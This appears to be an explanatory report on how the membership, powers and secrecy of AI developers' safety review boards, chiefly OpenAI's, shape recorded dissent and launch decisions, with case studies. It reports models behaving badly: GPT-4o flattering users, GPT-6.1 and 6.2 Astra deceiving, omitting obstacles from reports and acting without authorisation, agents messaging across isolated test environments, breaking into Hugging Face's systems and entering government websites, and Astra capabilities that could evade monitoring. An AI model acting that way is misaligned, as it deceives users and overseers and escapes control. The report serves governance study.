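# How the Composition of Safety Review Boards Affects Dissent and Launch Decisions at AI Developers

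## Launch review boards and what counts as dissent

A launch review board is a standing group that assesses a new AI model or product for safety before its developer launches it. A launch can be a release to users or wider deployment inside the company. Some boards are advisory, so the company's leadership may reject their recommendations, while others are binding and can block or delay a launch themselves. Members may be employees, directors who do not work for the company, or invited outsiders. Dissent is an objection to a proposed launch, or to the safety finding behind it, that a reviewer states to the board or to the people who decide.

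Comparing boards does not show whether insiders and outsiders object at different rates, or why, because the boards differ in membership, power and secrecy all at once. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that advises management in private. It also has a Safety and Security Committee of outside directors, which can delay a release and keeps its proceedings confidential. If the committee objected twice as often as the group, it might be because outsiders are bolder than employees, because their objections carry more weight, or because only the hard cases reach them.

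Outsiders cannot make even that crude comparison. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In an interview published in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* in November 2025, he said the committee could request that OpenAI delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode told the same reporters it was too early to know whether OpenAI's safety commitments would matter a great deal or were just words on paper. OpenAI has since disclosed particular delays, but it does not appear to have published any votes, minutes or counts of objections.

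### One launch, from test results to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and documented the preceding four weeks in some detail. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only the goal. In early August, after internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House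 official described the company's notice to the government about the delay as voluntary.

OpenAI (2025) described its internal Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigations. The group advises leadership, which makes the decisions, and a board committee sits above leadership. When OpenAI made that committee independent in 2024, it said that leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

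Somebody could have objected to Astra at four or more points: among the evaluators, in the advisory group, in the leadership and on the committee. What happened at each is not public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that it now believed the safeguards were sufficient. Neither that post nor the release-day summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), names a reviewing body or mentions a vote. The formal finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, begins "we determined", which could refer to a unanimous advisory group, a divided one, or a leadership that overruled its advisers.

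OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a later description of the process, is no more definite. It says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so a reader cannot tell whether either body considered a given case.

### From employee to government tester

"Internal" and "external" are two ends of a scale with several positions between them. The table shows the usual arrangement for each position, though individual contracts vary.

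| Position | Who pays | Who can end the role | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The developer, through salary and often shares | The developer, by dismissal or transfer | Test results, internal systems and colleagues' doubts, within the limits of the job |
| Outside director | The company or foundation on whose board the director sits | Whoever elects the board, often the other directors | Management's briefings, plus whatever the board asks for |
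| Paid adviser | The developer, through fees | The developer, by ending the term or closing the council | Papers that the developer prepares |
| Contracted assessor | Usually the developer; sometimes a grant-maker | The developer, by not inviting the assessor again | A version of the model, for a set purpose and time |
| Government tester | The state | The state, though the developer may be able to withhold access | What the developer agrees to provide, or what the law compels it to |

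Reviewers further down the table depend less on the developer for their income, but they also tend to see less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, examined Astra before release. According to the system card, AISI had little testing time and could not complete its agentic (multi-step) evaluations of how far overseers can monitor the model. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. AISI concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. That silence does not show agreement with the launch, because AISI could not complete the tests that might have given it grounds to object.

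An outside assessor with narrow access can still examine one risk in depth. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received a pre-release version of Astra and a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests the way the released model does. It ran its capability tests with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. Few employees outside the relevant teams are likely to have examined biological risk so closely. But expertise in biology does not give an assessor a vote on the launch.

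Developers do not pay government testers and cannot dismiss them, but in Britain the testers rely on developers' cooperation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that British regulation lacked, among other things, statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop. The AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

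One person can also hold two positions. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He is an outside director at the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board, and he also has a role at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to AISI. Calling him "external" is correct but omits most of what might affect his willingness to object, so the three questions at the head of the table are more informative than the label, as they are for anyone else.

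### The forms that disagreement takes

Much disagreement never reaches a board. A reviewer may mention doubts only to a friend, or to nobody. Such private disagreement falls outside the definition of dissent because the people deciding do not hear it. It is sometimes reported secondhand. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced unreleased models could become too capable to release safely. The report, which relied on unnamed sources, is decent evidence that such doubts exist, but it does not show how many people hold them or whether anyone raised them with a review board.

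An objection becomes dissent when the reviewer tells the board or the decision-makers about it. If the reviewer only raises it aloud in a meeting, it may be lost once the meeting ends. Only recorded dissent, which appears in a vote, the minutes or a written review, can be counted later. Conditional approval can leave an objection out of the vote record. A member who asks for a delay until the company adds a safeguard has objected to the launch as first proposed, but if the company adds the safeguard and the member then votes yes, the vote record shows only the yes.

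Resignations and public criticism are much easier to see than dissent within a review board, but they are poor substitutes for a record of it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of playing with people's lives. David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards and criticised its risk culture, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian account that draws on Agence France-Presse. Both criticised general company conduct, so neither departure can be counted as a vote against a particular model. When a reviewer leaves, the board also loses someone who was inclined to object, so its later votes may look more harmonious.

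Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους* reported that three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn wrote to its directors and safety committees and then published the letter. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. They asked the company in the letter to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor. Although they addressed the letter to the people who oversee launches, it belongs under public criticism because they no longer worked at OpenAI and were objecting to a line of research, which is broader than a launch.

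The same objection can take several of these forms in turn, from a private worry to a memo to a resignation letter, so adding up the forms would count it more than once. Outsiders mostly see the last two, which come from people for whom the internal route failed or who never trusted it, and nobody can work out a rate of dissent from that group alone.

### Why a low dissent rate is ambiguous

Suppose a board receives 20 launch proposals in a year. Members object to five of them in early discussions, and the product teams withdraw all five. The other 15 pass unanimously. The rate of recorded dissent is zero, even though the board stopped a quarter of the proposals.

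Suppose two more boards each approve all 20 of their proposals unanimously, so their dissent rates are also zero. On one, the members examined every proposal and honestly agreed, while on the other, several members thought five of the launches were unsafe and kept quiet. Publishing the number of withdrawn proposals would distinguish the first board from these two, but not these two from each other. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what members believed before they voted.

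Filtering of this kind can also reverse a comparison between insiders and outsiders. Suppose that employees on the first board see drafts, while its outside directors see only final proposals. The five early objections all come from employees. Of the 15 proposals that reach the vote, one draws a single "no", from an outside director. In the vote record, outside directors dissented on about 7% of launches and employees on none, so anyone working from the minutes would conclude that the outsiders were more willing to object. Counting every stated objection gives the opposite ranking, because the employees objected to 5 of the 20 proposals they saw, or 25%. The two rankings differ only because the employees saw the proposals earlier, and nobody on the board hid anything.

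Something like this may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back on 28 September 2026. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users. Neither account mentions a board vote or names an objector. If OpenAI never formally proposed the launch to the Safety and Security Committee, the committee's vote record would not mention it.

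It is also unclear whether the researchers' objection changed the decision. Jain described a trade-off between keeping the model within scope and having it persist when a task gets difficult. A manager looking at the same test results might have held the model back even if no one had objected.

Developers are moving some of this filtering to an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that same day, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. A model that fails in training never becomes a launch proposal, so it is missing from both the count of objections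 and the total number of proposals they would be measured against.

A model can be held back without any reviewer dissenting. Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass what OpenAI called blocking alignment evaluations. Failing one of these tests has the same effect as a successful objection. Product teams may also stop asking for approval once they know what a board will refuse, so a board known to be strict could go for years with very little to vote on.

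A usable record of dissent would have to start well before the vote. It would list each proposal as the team first submitted it, every objection with its date and the objector's position, the changes that followed, the reason for any withdrawal, and the final decision. It would still omit doubts that members never voiced.

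## What developers' published rules say about who sits and who decides

OpenAI's rules require the company to record what its internal reviewers decided and why, but not who disagreed. OpenAI has published who appoints the advisory group and what each of its two review bodies can do to a launch, but not how either body settles a split vote or what members earn for serving.

### OpenAI's internal advisory group

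OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fullest account of the company's Safety Advisory Group, whose members are senior employees. Before a covered launch, a model goes through automated tests, and staff compile the results into a report on its capabilities. The group then decides that the model has crossed a risk threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper testing. For a model over a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose changes.

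The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. The group does make the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. That could matter because a model outside the framework does not need the group's review.

Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. An employee in the group who objects to a launch is therefore opposing the plans of people who control their job and will decide within a year whether to reappoint them. Whether this silences anyone depends on what leadership wants from the group, since a CEO who valued objections could use the same power to keep members who raise them. The framework's appendix on decision-making has no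 rules about removing members early or paying them for serving.

It has no voting rule either, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. If five of six members thought a model's safeguards were too weak and the chair disagreed, the chair could apparently still send leadership a recommendation to launch. OpenAI may have unwritten practices that prevent this.

The framework also calls for the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so a member who wants to stop a launch has to explain why a smaller remedy would not be enough. This probably turns some outright objections into conditional approvals.

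OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, apart from highly sensitive details. Colleagues might find out if the CEO overruled the group, which gives the CEO some reason to hesitate. These rules would not help a member whom the chair overruled, because OpenAI only has to document the group's reasoning. OpenAI also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying a model, but it does not list the group's recommendation among the things it will publish.

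The group judges launches largely from reports that other employees write. In an earlier beta version of the framework, OpenAI assigned testing and regular reporting to a Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. Whether the team still exists matters for dissent because an advisory group has little to object to if nobody brings it worrying results.

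### How the safety committee lost its employees

When OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six of its nine members worked for the company (OpenAI, 2024). They were the chief executive, Sam Altman, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The other three, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, were outside directors. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June when he became a director, which raised the number of outsiders to four. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

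The first task of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, and the resulting recommendations included independent oversight. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists a new membership with no employees, made up of Zico Kolter as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

The September 2024 reorganisation changed the committee's membership and also gave it the power to delay a release, so even a complete list of objections from before and after could not separate the effects of the two changes.

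The reorganisation also removed the heads of the safety and security teams from the committee. Besides briefings from leadership, the new committee would have "regular engagement" with representatives of those teams. A head of safety systems who sits on a committee can contradict the chief executive's account of a test on the spot, but a guest can do so only if they are invited and the subject comes up. But with Altman in the room, four of his senior staff and his chief scientist would have had to object in front of him.

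### The promises to California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that its Safety and Security Committee would stay in the nonprofit and could require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

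That last provision widens the grounds for dissent. An internal reviewer using the Preparedness Framework asks whether a model has crossed a threshold in one of three areas (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). A committee member can object to a model even if it is below all of those thresholds. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

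How strong the committee's power is depends on wording that OpenAI has not published. The California memorandum refers both to a power to halt releases and to "an effective approval right", which a contract between the nonprofit and the company was to create. If a launch needs the committee's approval, a deadlock blocks it, but if the committee must act to stop a launch, a deadlock lets it proceed. The committee had four members in September 2024, so it could have split two against two. A single objector's vote could then have decided whether the launch was blocked under an approval rule, but could not have stopped it under a halt rule.

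The agreements help the committee's chair more than its other members. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all meetings of the board and its committees, and he receives the same information as the directors. He therefore has more information than an outsider usually would.

Directors dealing with safety and security questions must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director could still vote with revenue in mind and give a safety reason, because nobody can inspect a director's motives. But a director who objects to a launch can cite the rule if a colleague complains about the cost of a delay. The rule also covers the Foundation's own financial interest, since it is a shareholder. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, valued the Foundation's stake at nearly $200 billion.

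According to Not For Private Gain, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board when the group published its review in September 2026. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards after the restructuring, both run businesses that are OpenAI customers. The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides who counts as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each.

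### Paul Christiano's two roles

Both agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, appears to meet the Delaware version. The California memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". Christiano would qualify if "current" means serving at the deadline, but not if it means already a director in October 2025.

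Christiano is an unusual outsider because he led OpenAI's alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation presented him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Its announcement does not specify his term, his pay, or whether he still has any equity from his time as an employee.

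According to the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The recusal keeps his OpenAI role from influencing government tests, but it does not exclude him from any Safety and Security Committee decisions.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

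Outsiders therefore know something of what Christiano believed before any vote, but it would be hard to use that to interpret his votes. Someone who thinks the industry is on a dangerous path could reasonably approve a particular model with good safeguards, so repeated approvals from Christiano would not show that he had given in to pressure.

### The seven points side by side

The table compares OpenAI's two bodies, drawing on the Preparedness Framework, the company's announcements about the committee, and the agreements with the attorneys general. "None given" means these documents contain no rule on the point.

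| Point | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By OpenAI's leadership | A committee of the Foundation's board; method of selection not given |
| Term and removal | One year, renewable by leadership; no rule on early removal | None given |
| Pay and equity | None given | None given |
| Information | Reports on capabilities and safeguards; may seek independent expert opinions | Briefings and any reports it requires; the chair also sees the company board's information |
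| Voting rule | None given; the chair makes final decisions | None given |
| Power over a launch | Recommends; leadership may reject | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| Record of dissent | The company documents the group's decision and reasoning; no rule on minority views | None given |

The committee has more power than the other body, but almost everything else about it is less well documented. OpenAI has not published the board resolution of 15 September 2024, which defines the committee's authority and may contain some of the missing rules. The gap on directors' pay is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because American nonprofits report that pay in their annual tax filings.

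The table leaves out the board's resources. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) treats these as one of five design choices. The other four are the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, and how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company. Even a board with a binding vote can't use it well unless its members have enough time and technical help to find the flaw in a safety case that a whole company has prepared.

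Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its charitable work. The committee's members are part-time. They could address this through the California memorandum, which requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the nonprofit's board settle disagreements about what is reasonable. It is not known whether the committee has requested any staff or resources.

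### The framework that OpenAI is rewriting

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was doing so because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

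The measures announced that day were mostly technical. OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring takes about 20% more computing. It may give reviewers more to object to, but it does not change who appoints them or who can overrule them.

OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version that autumn. It was still using the existing framework's threshold when it classed Astra as Critical on 1 September. On 29 September, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company said it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI still named the same two reviewing bodies in its November account of how it manages risk.

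Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework listed no such safeguards for Astra's reviewers to apply, because OpenAI expected to update it before a model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards as the need arose.

Without a written test for "good enough", a reviewer who objects to a launch cannot show that it fails and has to rely on personal judgement, which a determined manager can dismiss more easily. The manager cannot show that the launch passes either, but a reviewer who is an employee and depends on leadership for reappointment may worry more about being unable to prove the objection.

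### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic gave one named official a larger part in the decision. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, so an internal reviewer had to persuade those two people. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

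The same policy let employees report breaches anonymously to the officer. Anthropic promised rules that would protect them from retaliation and send complaints about the officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. This promise covered former employees, whose severance contracts could otherwise keep them from speaking.

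The Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, and its main power is to choose members of the company's board, eventually a majority. In the design that Anthropic published in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The term is as short as that of an OpenAI advisory group member, but Anthropic's management does not control its renewal. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust has no direct vote on launches, but a trustee who thinks a model is unsafe can tell the company or help choose different directors for future decisions.

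Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, response plans for dangerous capabilities went to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. The framework did not name the councils' members or give a voting rule. Under Microsoft's framework from the same month, the executives in charge of its AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision. Both companies may have more detailed internal rules, but it is unclear from the published frameworks whether one objecting council member or adviser could delay a decision.

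### Which objectors the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bars developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or a manager. The danger must be a specific and substantial one to public safety, arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their officers and directors quarterly on the reports it receives.

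The law probably protects internal launch reviewers as employees, but many of their objections probably don't qualify as protected reports. "This test was too short to tell us much" is a good reason to delay a launch, but it falls well short of describing a specific and substantial danger. The law does not protect outside directors and advisers, because they are not employees. They usually have less to lose, though the law would not help a paid adviser whose contract the company quietly declined to renew.

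The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to addressing ordinary disagreement. Its safety chapter lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including room for staff to challenge decisions about severe risks, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for the people who assess the risks, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. Signatories are also expected to assign oversight of severe risks, for example to a board committee or another suitably independent body. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign the code.

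OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses both sets of rules. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees severe risks for EU purposes. Material changes to the document go to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI must publish its reasons for the changes within 30 days. The document refers readers to the appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a launch.

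The choice of document matters because OpenAI can be penalized under the California law for breaking the newer framework. Not For Private Gain called that framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and pointed out that it does not have the Safety Advisory Group decide whether safeguards are sufficient. The group has only a modest role, since the company's written justification for accepting a risk draws on its recommendations "as available and appropriate". A regulator might find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken this commitment by ignoring the group.

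### How members use the powers they have

According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay "two times" and had met no pushback when it used its authority. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that the request itself had delayed the model.

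A count of formal objections would miss those requests. The testimony leaves out how many launches the committee reviewed, which members wanted the delays, and whether anyone wanted a delay that the others refused. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays management will accept.

A right to information has a similar limit, since whoever holds it has to know what to ask for. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents in supposedly separate test environments were exchanging messages. The committee could have demanded a report on this at any time, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the messages.

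## When employees objected to a launch

The best-documented employee objections all come from OpenAI, where a lawsuit, several leaks and the company's own explanations have made internal disputes public. The company launched anyway in one case and regretted it within days, and in another it abandoned a model weeks before its planned release.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

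Before launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. These employees talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, work that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour gave generally good results, though none of the tests required for launch covered sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other people's. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' subjective impressions alone, but decided to launch it. In its account, OpenAI does not name the person who decided or mention a review board.

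The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model for this update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Its A/B tests partly rely on the same kind of rating, so a model trained to win approval was likely to do well on them. The testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour.

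OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. The company largely agreed, calling the launch "the wrong call". It has not said what happened to the testers.

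OpenAI also changed its launch review, promising to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. This helps testers who sense a problem they can't yet name. It does not specify how many testers must be uneasy, or how uneasy they must be, before a launch stops.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that some of OpenAI's safety researchers had a similar difficulty that spring. They had worked with a team at MIT to analyse survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team.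 Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Their doubts may have been justified, because people who are already lonely might chat more.

The company did not pursue the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Nobody seems to have formally rejected it, so a list of the company's decisions might not include it.

### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

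The American Bazaar recounts that in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would let verified adults have erotic conversations. Ryan Beiermeister, the company's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan. According to da Costa's *OpenAI’s X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt*, a secondary account openly hostile to the plan, she warned colleagues that the safeguards against child exploitation were insufficient and that the feature could harm users. The account does not mention her taking the objection to a review board.

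OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency. She called the allegation "absolutely false". In a statement quoted by Landymore, OpenAI denied that her exit was related to concerns she had raised there.

In February OpenAI postponed adult mode but did not cancel it, da Costa reports. By then the company's advisory council on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature. The software that estimates users' ages had also initially classed about 12% of minors as adults. Either the council's opposition or the software's errors could explain the delay, even if Beiermeister's earlier warnings had no effect.

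Da Costa suggests that the dismissal looked like "strategic housecleaning". The evidence is the order of events, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* also takes from the Journal's anonymous sources. Retaliation would produce that order, but so would a genuine complaint against someone who happened to oppose a product. To tell the two apart, an investigator would want to know when the colleague complained, whether he had a stake in adult mode, how OpenAI treated similar complaints against executives who had not opposed anything, and whether other opponents of the feature kept their jobs.

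Most of her colleagues presumably couldn't answer these questions either. An employee who thought there was even a one in five chance of retaliation would have some reason not to raise the next objection. OpenAI could not easily reassure them, because convincing evidence would expose the people in a personnel case.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor and partner at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. The known disputes about the board are over whether a model needed its review at all.

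Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the board. She said this was false. Her video deposition was shown in court in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

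If Murati's account is right, a false statement about the rules could have kept a model from reaching the reviewers, so no one would have had to outvote them. OpenAI's current framework makes this harder because the Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, but someone still has to tell the group about them.

Murati had reasons to be hostile to Altman. She testified that he had undermined her as technology chief and set executives against one another, and she has since left and co-founded her own AI company. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive, which makes a simple grudge less likely. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not show who was right about the model, because the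 lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

The other dispute concerns GPT-4, which Microsoft tested on users in India before the joint board had approved it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Murati and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had also complained about his management style. GPT-4 had been publicly available for eight months when the board dismissed him. Altman returned within days, and Murati and Sutskever left the following year.

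A complaint that someone skipped a review usually comes too late to affect that launch. It can still make skipping another review riskier for that person, if whoever hears the complaint can impose discipline and enforce it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also did things users had not authorised, without checking with them first. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though the original Wall Street Journal report did not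 name them.

There were good reasons to launch the model. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. It was also less prone to what Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, called laziness, though there is a trade-off between reducing laziness and keeping a model within the scope of its task.

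OpenAI cancelled the release on 28 September and turned to making later models safer. The company did not say who made the decision. Associated Press (2026) gave the researchers' concerns as the reason, while Jain cited test results. Both accounts could be right, since the researchers may have run the tests and then argued from the results. Their names are not public, so nobody outside the company can check whether speaking up helped or hurt them.

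The timing was commercially awkward because OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new models. But launching would also have been awkward. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after AI agents accessed government websites without authorisation, and its president was due at the White House the next day. Researchers who objected that week had a more receptive audience than they would have had a year earlier.

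Jasper Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The next release illustrates his worry. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

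That is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have relied on the stronger safeguards it says it applied. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard for release under commercial pressure. Scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests would help narrow down the explanations, but the comparison quoted from the card is with GPT-6 Astra.

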